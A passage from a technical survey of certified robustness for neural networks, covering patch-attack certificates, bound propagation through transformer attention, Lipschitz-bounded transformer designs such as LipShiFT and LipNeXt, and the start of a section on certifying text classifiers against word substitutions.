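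PatchGuard had the best earlier certified accuracy for a 2% patch, 26.0%, but its certificates don't extend to patches larger than the one it was tuned for. Widening ViT-B's strips to 37 pixels raised its accuracy on unaltered images to 73.2%, close to an ordinary ResNet-50's 76.1%, with almost no loss of certified accuracy. Using only every tenth strip cut the time to 3.2 seconds and lowered certified accuracy for a 2% patch slightly, to 36.9%.

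### Covering the patch with masks

A strip contains so little of the image that the classifier often mislabels it. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) keeps most of the image and uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is. The certificate requires the classifier to label the original image correctly under every pair of masks.

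Suppose an image meets this condition and an attacker adds a patch. PatchCleanser first applies each mask alone. One of the masks covers the patch, and the image with that mask gets the correct label, so if all the masked images get the same label, it is correct. If their labels differ, PatchCleanser adds a second mask to each masked image whose label differs from the majority, trying every mask in turn. An image with the wrong label can't keep it under every second mask, because one of them covers the patch and restores the correct label. The image whose first mask covers the patch gets the correct label under every second mask, so PatchCleanser can identify the correct label.

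With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image and had 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images, far better than strip-based defences had achieved a year earlier. *CertMask* (2025) still uses PatchCleanser as its main baseline and tries to choose the masks more efficiently. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies a weaker property, that the correct label remains among the model's $k$ highest-ranked labels.

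Some certificates guarantee that an attack will be detected, not that the label will be correct. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 70.1% for a vision transformer against a 2% patch, compared with 64.9% for earlier detection methods. A ResNet reached 73.6%. These figures aren't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because detection only has to raise an alarm when a patch might have changed the label. A system that relies on alarms also needs a way to handle the images it rejects, including false alarms.

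*MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch when the system receives them. It compares its method with PatchCURE, a faster masking method, and CrossCert, which uses smoothing. The strip-counting rule can also handle this case in principle. If the patched image has a lead of more than $2\Delta$, the original must have the same label, because the two differ only within one patch. But an effective patch usually reduces the lead, so fewer attacked images than clean ones will qualify.

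## Proving bounds by following a set of inputs through attention

Bound propagation uses the network's weights and involves no sampling, unlike randomised smoothing. It encloses every allowed input in a simple shape, such as a box, and computes another shape that contains every output the first layer can produce from them. It then does the same for each later layer. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the final shape, no allowed change to the input can alter the predicted label.

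### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Take a classifier with two labels, and let $y_c$ and $y_o$ be its scores for the correct label and the other one. The label is stable over the perturbation set $S$ if

$$m = \min_{\delta \in S} \big[\, y_c(x+\delta) - y_o(x+\delta) \,\big] > 0.$$

A complete verifier can always determine whether this is true, given enough time. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on $m$. If the bound is positive, the label is certified. If it isn't, either the label is unstable or the bound is too loose, and the result doesn't show which. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls the second case a false alarm.

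Complete verification becomes impractical as networks grow. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a ReLU network is linear once we know which ReLUs are active. If the allowed inputs can switch 100 of them on or off, there may be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations. Complete methods can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, according to a 2017 proof cited in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). No known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

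Attention makes this harder because it uses products and exponentials, which don't split into linear pieces. Liu and colleagues mention an exact method for transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax, but it scales worse than incomplete methods. Most researchers working on transformers therefore accept false alarms and try to make them rarer.

### The product of two uncertain numbers

Linear layers are easy to handle because the image of a box under a linear map is simple to describe. Attention is harder because it multiplies queries by keys, and attention weights by values, and the allowed changes can affect both factors in each product.

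Suppose a query entry $x$ and a key entry $y$ both lie in $[0.9, 1.1]$, so their product lies in $[0.81, 1.21]$. This interval is correct, but it omits how the product depends on $x$ and $y$. If the next step computes $xy - x$, interval arithmetic gives $[0.81 - 1.1,\; 1.21 - 0.9] = [-0.29, 0.31]$. The true range is only $[-0.11, 0.11]$, because the product tends to be large when $x$ is large.

Linear relaxation keeps this connection by bounding the product between two planes. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, Shi and colleagues use

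$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y,$$

which in the example becomes

$$0.9x + 0.9y - 0.81 \;\le\; xy \;\le\; 1.1x + 0.9y - 0.99.$$

The lower plane is $(x-0.9)(y-0.9)$ below the product, and the upper plane is $(x-0.9)(1.1-y)$ above it. Both gaps are always between 0 and 0.04. Subtracting $x$ from both planes gives exactly the true range of $xy-x$, $[-0.11, 0.11]$.

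To see how slack builds up over layers, suppose each layer takes a number $t$ and outputs $t(2-t)$. If $t$ starts in $[0.9, 1.1]$, then $2-t$ is also in $[0.9, 1.1]$, so the first layer's output is again a product of two numbers in that range.

| Layers | True range | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.9999 to 1 | 0.64 to 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.99999999 to 1 | 0.36 to 1.96 |

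The interval doubles in width at every layer, while the true range shrinks almost to a point. The two planes give a range of 0.99 to 1.03 after one layer, which is much tighter but still too wide.

When planes bound a product, the gap they leave grows with the width of the factors' ranges. If both ranges have width $w$, the gap can reach $w^2$, which is 0.04 for a width of 0.2 but 4 for a width of 2. An attention head that uses 64 numbers per query sums 64 such products for each score. The gaps widen the ranges that enter the next layer, which makes the gaps there larger.

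### The softmax and the weighted average

Shi and colleagues break the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a line joining two points on it bounds it from above between them, and any tangent bounds it from below. The same approach bounds the reciprocal of the sum. The division is then another product of two uncertain numbers, as is each attention weight times its value.

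Bounding each weight separately ignores the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted average is exactly 10, but separate intervals give a range from 8 to 12. Shi and colleagues did not use this constraint, but a later method did, according to *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

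### Certified radii for one to three layers

Shi and colleagues describe their method as the first for verifying transformers. They tested it on sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. The attacker may move the vectors of only one or two words, each by up to $\varepsilon$.

The method bounds each neuron by linear functions of the layer before, then substitutes backwards until the bounds depend only on the perturbed word vectors. Suppose the final lower bound is $a \cdot x' + b$, where $x'$ can be anywhere within an $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the original vector $x_0$. Its smallest value is

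$$a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \|a\|_2.$$

If this is positive, the radius $\varepsilon$ is certified. With two perturbed words, the formula subtracts one such term for each.

Substituting backwards through attention takes a lot of computation because every position depends on every other, so a text of $n$ words needs bounds for $n^2$ pairs. Shi and colleagues instead work forwards through each attention layer and write its bounds directly as functions of the few perturbed words. For the other layers, they substitute backwards only to the nearest attention layer and use the bounds already stored there. This cuts the number of matrices by a factor of about $n$.

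On small models trained on Yelp reviews, the combined method certified an average $\ell_2$ radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. The fully backward method certified 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the fully forward method certified 0.599 in 12 seconds.

The main experiments used models with one to three layers, four attention heads and a vector of 256 numbers for each token. Shi and colleagues trained them from scratch and simplified their layer normalisation, the step that rescales each token's vector, to get tighter bounds. They left out large pretrained models such as BERT because these were too difficult to verify tightly. The table shows average $\ell_2$ radii for ten test sentences. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

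| Dataset and layers | One word, intervals | One word, linear bounds | Distance to nearest word that flips the label | Two words, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.290 |
| Yelp, 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.078 |
| Yelp, 3 | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.035 |
| SST, 1 | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 0.229 |
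| SST, 2 | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.149 |
| SST, 3 | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 0.083 |

With intervals, each extra layer divides the radius by several hundred or more. Linear bounds do far better, but on Yelp the radius still falls by 85% between one layer and three. The distance to the nearest word that flips the label hardly changes, so most of the fall probably comes from slack and not from weaker models. That distance is only an upper limit on the true radius, however, since a point between words could flip the label sooner. (The two-word tests used shorter sentences, so their radii aren't directly comparable with the others.)

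The radii seem to reflect how the classifiers work. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly emotional), the words with the smallest certified radii relative to the length of their vectors averaged 0.57, while those with the largest averaged 0.01. Ranking words by gradient size separated emotional words from neutral ones much less clearly, with averages of 0.47 and 0.40.

These certificates cover a changed word only if its vector lies within the radius. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that they don't cover inserted or deleted words.

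### Zonotopes and DeepT

A zonotope is a shape that can record how different numbers vary together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a centre $c$ plus movement along fixed directions $g_i$, called generators:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

In the earlier example, $t = 1 + 0.1\alpha$ and $2 - t = 1 - 0.1\alpha$ share the same coefficient. Their product is $1 - 0.01\alpha^2$, and $\alpha^2$ lies between 0 and 1, so the exact range is 0.99 to 1. But a zonotope can't contain the term $\alpha^2$, so the product becomes $0.995 + 0.005\beta$, where $\beta$ is a new coefficient with no connection to $\alpha$. If $x$ and $y$ vary independently, their product similarly becomes $1 + 0.1\alpha_1 + 0.1\alpha_2 + 0.01\beta$, which ranges from 0.79 to 1.21, slightly wider than the interval bound.

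Each nonlinear step can add generators, and more generators take more time to process. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that verifiers therefore remove some along the way. It traces zonotopes to 2005 work on other kinds of systems and their first use on neural networks to 2018.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) adapted zonotopes to attention in a verifier called DeepT. The coefficients of an ordinary zonotope vary independently, so it suits an $\ell_\infty$ ball but encloses an $\ell_2$ ball only loosely. DeepT adds coefficients whose combined $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm is limited. The paper reports average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the previous best method. DeepT also certified long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Trying all the combinations would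 take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### Tighter bounds on the softmax

Wei and colleagues looked for better bounds on the softmax alone. Their bounds follow the softmax's curve where it bends the way convex optimisation requires, and use straight lines elsewhere.

With two tokens, the attention weight of the first is $1/(1+e^d)$, where $d$ is the second token's score minus the first's. Suppose $d$ can be anywhere between −2 and 2. At $d = 0$ the true weight is 0.5, and their formulas give these bounds at that point:

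| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant over the whole range | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Straight lines, as in earlier verifiers | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Curves for the exponentials and reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Curves for the logarithm of the softmax | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The linear upper bound is worse here than the constant one, so earlier verifiers could lose a lot of precision in a single softmax. Wei and colleagues proved that the logarithmic upper bound is always at least as tight as the other curved upper bound. In their numerical tests, it roughly halved the average gap. The logarithmic lower bound reduced the average gap by a factor of three or more in some cases.

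These gains are for a single softmax and don't translate directly into certified radii. The new bounds are also curved, so they require a convex optimiser and can't simply replace the linear bounds that Shi and colleagues use in their substitutions.

### Blending two planes

A product has a second upper plane. In the example, both

$$A = 1.1x + 0.9y - 0.99 \quad \text{and} \quad B = 0.9x + 1.1y - 0.99$$

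lie on or above $xy$. Shi and colleagues always use $A$, but $B$ is lower when $x$ is larger than $y$. Taking the lower of the two at every point would be tighter, but the result is no longer a plane, and the number of pieces to track would grow exponentially through the network.

Liu and colleagues rewrite the minimum using a ReLU, for which earlier work had developed good linear bounds. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

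$$\min(A, B) = A - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - B) \;\le\; (1-\alpha)A + \alpha B.$$

The right-hand side is again a plane. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, it is $x + y - 0.99$, and its largest gap above the product falls from 0.04 to 0.02. They treat the lower planes the same way.

One version of the method uses a quick rule to set $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 for each product. A slower version adjusts all the $\alpha$ values by gradient descent to raise the final lower bound, and stops when the bound becomes positive. Every permitted $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so a poor search can leave a robust input uncertified but can't produce a false certificate.

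Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers on 140 tasks each, perturbing one word under the $\ell_1$ norm. With one layer, the new planes made little difference. With six layers and a hidden size of 512, the quick rule gave a certified radius up to 1.8 times that of Shi and colleagues, and optimisation gave one up to 3.6 times as large as theirs. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. These are the largest gains on individual tasks, not averages, and the quick rule sometimes did worse than the original planes.

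Optimisation took between 34 and 97 times as long as Shi and colleagues' method. For the six-layer SST model, the average time was 11 seconds for their method, 13 seconds for the quick rule and 16 minutes for optimisation.

### Four layers, one at a time

Bounds can still get looser with depth even when the products are represented exactly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial zonotopes, which can store terms such as $\alpha^2$ and $\alpha_1\alpha_2$, and also enforces the constraint that attention weights add up to 1.

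The experiment used a tiny four-layer transformer with four tokens and eight numbers per token, and allowed every number in the input vectors to change by up to $\varepsilon$. The aim was to certify which position each token attends to most, not the classifier's label. The table compares the results of two ways of reaching the later layers with the share of 40 cases in which an attack failed to change that position.

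| Layer and $\varepsilon$ | Certified, one layer at a time | Certified, one linear approximation | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 0.005 | 12.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Fourth, 0.005 | 0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Third, 0.010 | 0% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Fourth, 0.010 | 0% | 72.5% | 75.0% |

Following the set of inputs one layer at a time certified only five of the 40 cases at the third layer and none at the fourth, although most of the attention patterns withstood the attack. The softmax, layer normalisation and activation functions aren't polynomials, so each adds independent generators to cover the error in approximating it. The next attention layer multiplies these generators together.

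In a two-layer model without the extra constraints on attention weights and layer normalisation, increasing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1 widened the average output range from 0.88 to 2,767. With the constraints enforced, the average range at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ was 8.9.

### The remedy and its unproved remainder

To avoid this growth, Zhang and colleagues treat all the layers before the one of interest as a single function $f$. They compute its Jacobian $J$, the matrix of its derivatives, once at the original input $x_0$. The linear approximation $f(x_0) + J\delta$ gives a zonotope whose number of generators doesn't depend on depth. They then add a remainder large enough, in principle, to cover the approximation's error. For output $i$, a valid remainder is

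$$\varepsilon \, \sup_{z} \big\| \nabla f_i(z) - \nabla f_i(x_0) \big\|_1,$$

where the supremum runs over every allowed input $z$.

That supremum is hard to compute for a transformer, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it by taking the largest value among 30 sampled inputs, adding a correction and multiplying by a safety factor of 1.5. The worst input may not be near any of the 30, so the result is not a proven bound. The certificates are therefore conditional on the unproved assumption that the estimated remainder is large enough.

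Zhang and colleagues argue that their method remains sound because a proven remainder is also available and is always larger than the estimate. But the estimate could still be too small, because the actual remainder may lie between the two. A certificate would be sound if it used the proven remainder, which comes from a limit on the whole network's sensitivity. That remainder is between 75 and about 2,000 times as large as the estimate. At the fourth layer with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the estimate is 0.061 and the proven remainder is 125, which is probably too large to certify anything.

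The results give reason to doubt some of the certificates. At the fourth layer with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the method certified 85% of cases, but the attack failed in only 80%. If both percentages are of the same 40 cases, at least two certificates must be false.

Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied the approach to GPT-2. With a safety factor of 1.5 on another sampled bound, an attack changed the output in two cases that the method had certified. They raised the factor to 2 and then found no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, BERT-tiny. Choosing the factor to remove known failures makes further failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

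### The largest transformers verified

GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, is the largest transformer that Zhang and colleagues claim to have verified from input to output. They certified that the most likely next token would stay the same for 98% of 50 inputs at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. All these certificates are conditional. Even if they are valid, none covers a change to the text, because a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of what it takes to reach the nearest other token.

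Only the results for GPT-2's first layer do not rely on the sampled remainder. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the method proved that the most-attended position would stay the same in 70.2% of cases, close to the 72.7% in which the attack failed. At the second layer, which needs the remainder, the method proved this in 47.9% of cases, while the attack failed in 78.1%.

The largest complete classifiers that these papers certify with a proven bound at every step are Liu and colleagues' six-layer models. Their layers contain roughly 9 million weights, compared with about 7 billion parameters in the chat models that GCG attacks. The certificates cover changes to a single word's vector.

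## Building transformers whose sensitivity is bounded

Bound propagation works on a network that someone has already trained, and its bounds get looser with depth. Another approach is to design the network so that its sensitivity has a known limit from the start. The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If a network turns an input $x$ into a list of scores $F(x)$, one for each label, and its Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, then

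$$\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every input and every change. (Randomised smoothing also bounds sensitivity, but by adding noise to the input instead of redesigning the network.)

### The margin certificate

The margin $M(x)$ is the highest score minus the second highest. The label can change only if some other score catches up with the top one. When the list of scores moves by a distance $r$, the difference between two of them changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$, which happens when one falls by $r/\sqrt{2}$ and the other rises by the same amount. The label is therefore certain to stay the same for every change with an $\ell_2$ size below

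$$R = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and top scores of 3 and 1, the certified radius is 1.41. Computing it takes one run of the network and no sampling.

The margin $M$ and the constant $L$ are informative only together, because multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged. Around one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues measured a margin of 10.2 for an ordinary ResNet, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a bounded constant had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image. Such networks need training that rewards large margins, for example by subtracting an offset from the correct label's score, so that the original score has to exceed every other score by more than the offset.

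### How layer constants multiply

The simplest bound on a network's constant is the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Twelve layers with a constant of 2 each give $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{2} \times 4{,}096} \approx 0.0017.$$

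The true constant may be much smaller than the product, because the layers may not all stretch the same change as much as they can. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

Skip connections make the problem worse. Even if a block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, adding its output to its input can double a change in the input, so twelve such blocks again give a bound of 4,096.

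Designers of convolutional networks avoid this growth by giving every layer a constant of 1, mostly with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The product of the constants is then 1 at any depth, and the matrices don't shrink the differences between inputs that the network needs for large margins. Standard attention layers can't be given a constant of 1.

### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

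In 2021 Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. This is because attention multiplies tokens together to get the scores, then multiplies the resulting weights by the tokens again. The softmax between these steps isn't the cause, since Luo and colleagues show that its own Lipschitz constant is only ½.

For example, suppose the tokens are the single numbers 0, $c$ and $-c$, and all three learned matrices equal 1. The first token's score for each token is the product of the two, which is always 0, so the three weights are equal and its output is 0. If the first token changes to $1/c$, its scores for the other two become 1 and −1. The weights shift to about 0.67 for $c$ and 0.09 for $-c$, and the output rises to about $0.58c$.

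| $c$ | Change in the first token | Change in its output | Magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.76 | 58 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 57.5 | 5,750 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 575 | 575,000 |

The magnification grows with $c^2$, so no constant bounds it for every $c$. This is because the slope of the weighted average with respect to the query equals the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. If every token lies between $-B$ and $B$, that variance, and therefore the slope, is at most $B^2$.

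Pixel values have a fixed range, so the inputs to a vision transformer's first attention layer are bounded. Bounding the whole network's sensitivity requires working out how large the tokens can become at every later layer, and the bound on attention's sensitivity grows with the square of that size.

Layer normalisation keeps token vectors at a moderate size, but it can greatly magnify small changes in its input. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which can be tiny. For example, it turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), magnifying the difference between them by a factor of 1,000. In practice, a small constant added to the denominator bounds the magnification, but the bound is very high.

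### Distance-based scores and cosine attention

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proposed replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example with $c = 10$, the two outer tokens then score about −100, so they have almost no weight in the first token's output. Moving the first token by 0.1 moves its output by 0.1. This attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues note that the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows.

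CertViT (Gupta and Verma, 2023) used distance-based attention for certification. It started from transformers pretrained on ImageNet and alternated between shrinking the layers' Lipschitz constants and recovering accuracy. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) reports that CertViT classified 75.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but certified only 33.1% at a radius of 36/255. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, it certified 2.3%.

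Papers on Lipschitz networks often use this radius. It is an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14 for the whole image, although it looks like a limit on each pixel. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.65/255 in a 32 by 32 colour image and 0.09/255 in a 224 by 224 one.

LipsFormer (Qi and colleagues, 2023) was designed to make training stable. It scores tokens by the cosine of the angle between query and key, which keeps the scores within a fixed range however long the vectors are. Its replacement for layer normalisation subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. LipsFormer also multiplies each block's output by a small weight before adding it to the skip connection. Menon and colleagues point out that the LipsFormer paper gives neither a Lipschitz constant for the finished network nor a certified accuracy.

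The cosine also requires dividing each vector by its length, which is safe only if a small constant is added to the denominator. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the official LipsFormer code sets this constant to zero, which may make a finite bound impossible.

### Limiting the weights throughout training

LipsFormer doesn't limit the weights during training, so a bound that is small at the start can grow as the network learns. Newhouse and colleagues instead cap the norm of every weight matrix after every update. They also divide attention scores by $d$, the length of each query and key, instead of $\sqrt{d}$, and remove layer normalisation. In a network with $N$ layers, the skip connection becomes a weighted average,

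$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

which has a constant of at most 1 if the block does. To bound the whole network, they first calculate how large the tokens can become at each layer and then use those sizes to bound each attention layer.

Their main aim was also stable training, though they mention robustness as a possible use. They trained language models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text:

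| Model | Cap on weight norms | Upper bound on the constant | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Their run of LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% |
| Capped weights | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| Capped weights, four times as much text | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% |

Matching the ordinary transformer's accuracy raised the bound from 10 to $10^{264}$, which is useless for certification at any realistic margin. The actual constant is probably far smaller, but a certificate has to use the proven bound. On a large batch of text, the largest activation in the model with the larger bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, so the model seems to operate far from the worst case that the bound assumes.

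On a smaller task, a transformer trained on Shakespeare's text kept a small bound, below 2, and still reached 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than that of a public baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The robustness tests used small feed-forward image classifiers instead of transformers. Two classifiers each had about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with sensitivity bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks got stronger. This is evidence that limiting the weights helps against attacks, but it doesn't certify robustness.

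### Attention with a constant of 1

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed an attention layer with a constant of 1 for changes to the query. It subtracts the weighted average from the token instead of adding it:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \eta \sum_j w_j\, A y_j, \qquad w_j \propto e^{\,x \cdot A y_j}.$$

Here the $y_j$ are the context tokens, $A$ is a learned matrix and $\eta$ is a step size. As in the example with single numbers, the slope of the average is a variance, which can't exceed the squared length of the longest $A y_j$. If $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by that squared length, the slope of the whole layer stays between −1 and 1. With $A = 1$ and tokens no larger than 10, $\eta$ can be at most 0.02, so the layer moves a token by at most 0.2.

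The constant of 1 holds only while the context stays fixed. Changing the context has a finite effect, but the bound on that effect depends on the inputs and the network's depth. An attacker who alters an image changes patches that serve as both query and context, so the constant doesn't apply to that attack. The paper's main result is that such transformers can approximate any function that satisfies similar limits on bounded inputs. This suggests the design isn't too restrictive, but it doesn't show that training would produce large margins.

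### LipShiFT replaces attention with shifts

LipShiFT, a transformer by Menon and colleagues, is designed for certification and uses no attention. It builds on ShiftViT, which moves some of the entries in each patch's vector to the neighbouring patches. This spreads information across the image without learned weights, and moving numbers around can't magnify a change. LipShiFT also uses LipsFormer's normalisation and an activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

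The table shows the certified accuracy that Menon and colleagues report at 36/255. LiResNet, here in its 2024 version, is a convolutional network with the same number of parameters as LipShiFT.

| Network | How it mixes positions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | Distance-based attention | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 65.2% | 35.8% | 28.1% |
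| LiResNet | Convolutions | 78.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% |

LipShiFT certifies far more images than CertViT but fewer than LiResNet. LiResNet was trained with images from a diffusion model on all three datasets, whereas LipShiFT was trained without them on Tiny ImageNet, so the training data partly explains the gap on that dataset.

One step in LipShiFT's calculation is doubtful. Menon and colleagues multiply the network's constant by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the dropout rate, the share of activations switched off at random during training. The finished network runs without dropout, and they do not prove that its constant is smaller by this factor. With $p = 0.6$, the adjustment makes every certified radius 2.5 times as large. In their tests, this rate gave the highest certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, which they attribute to the adjustment.

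The certificates therefore hold only if this adjustment is valid. AutoAttack left LipShiFT with 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the certified 65.2%. This result gives no sign of false certificates, but AutoAttack may have missed some harmful changes.

### LipNeXt reaches two billion parameters

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, took the idea of shifts much further, in a network with neither attention nor convolution. They prove that if a convolution treats each channel separately, wraps around at the image's edges and preserves all distances, its filter can have only one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Apart from a possible change of sign, such a convolution is just a shift. Each block of LipNeXt computes

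$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^{T}\, \mathcal{S}(R(X + p)) + b\big),$$

where $X$ holds the vectors for all positions, $p$ encodes position, $R$ and $M$ are orthogonal matrices, and $\mathcal{S}$ shifts a quarter of the entries by one position up, down, left or right. The activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest alone. Every part has a constant of 1. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

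Earlier methods usually recomputed their orthogonal matrices from other parameters at every step, which is slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation at every update, using an approximation that takes only a few matrix multiplications. Once per pass through the data, it resets the matrix to the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. This made networks of one and two billion parameters practical to train. These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet:

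| Network | Parameters | Trained with generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.2% | 22.4% |

The two columns for LipNeXt come from separately trained networks. The larger network's accuracy on unaltered images was 57.0% when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% when trained for the larger one. Hu and colleagues claim a lead of about 3 percentage points at 36/255, but the lead is only 0.5 points over BRONet, a convolutional network with less than a twentieth as many parameters, when BRONet is trained with generated images. LipNeXt might also gain from such images, as it did on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt has a much clearer lead of 8 points over LiResNet.

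Smoothing still certifies far more images at that radius, 60.1% in Jang and colleagues' tests, but LipNeXt needs only one run per image.

### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training. They don't discuss CertViT or LipShiFT, whose results may contradict their claim about certified radii, depending on what counts as a transformer.

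CertViT keeps attention, and its results support the judgement. At the same radius, it certified less than half as many CIFAR-10 images as LiResNet and a much smaller share on the harder datasets. Furuya and colleagues mention two other designs for attention with a controlled Lipschitz constant, by Xu and others in 2023 and by anonymous authors in 2026, but give no certified accuracy for either. A result close to LiResNet's from either design would be a counterexample.

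LipShiFT is a better candidate if a model without attention counts as a transformer. On CIFAR-10, it certified more images than several older convolutional networks, which certified between 58% and 63%. On Tiny ImageNet, it certified 28.1% when trained without generated images. That is between the figures Hu and colleagues list for two convolutional networks also trained without them, LiResNet (26.2%) and BRONet (29.0%). These comparisons rely on LipShiFT's unproved dropout adjustment, and LipNeXt certified 35.0% on Tiny ImageNet without that adjustment.

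## Certifying text classifiers against changed words

Gaussian noise fails on words because the resulting vectors almost never match a token, which is also why small gradient steps fail. It also can't represent an inserted word, because it only changes existing vectors. Researchers therefore replace, mask or delete words at random instead, classify many edited copies and take a majority vote.

The proofs for all three kinds of noise start from the same fact. If an attacker changes only a few words, many random copies of the altered text are identical to copies of the original. The classifier gives identical copies the same label, so the attack can change only the votes from the remaining copies.

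### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) assumes that the attacker may replace every word in the text, but only with synonyms from a known table. Two words count as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8, after the vectors are adjusted to move antonyms apart.

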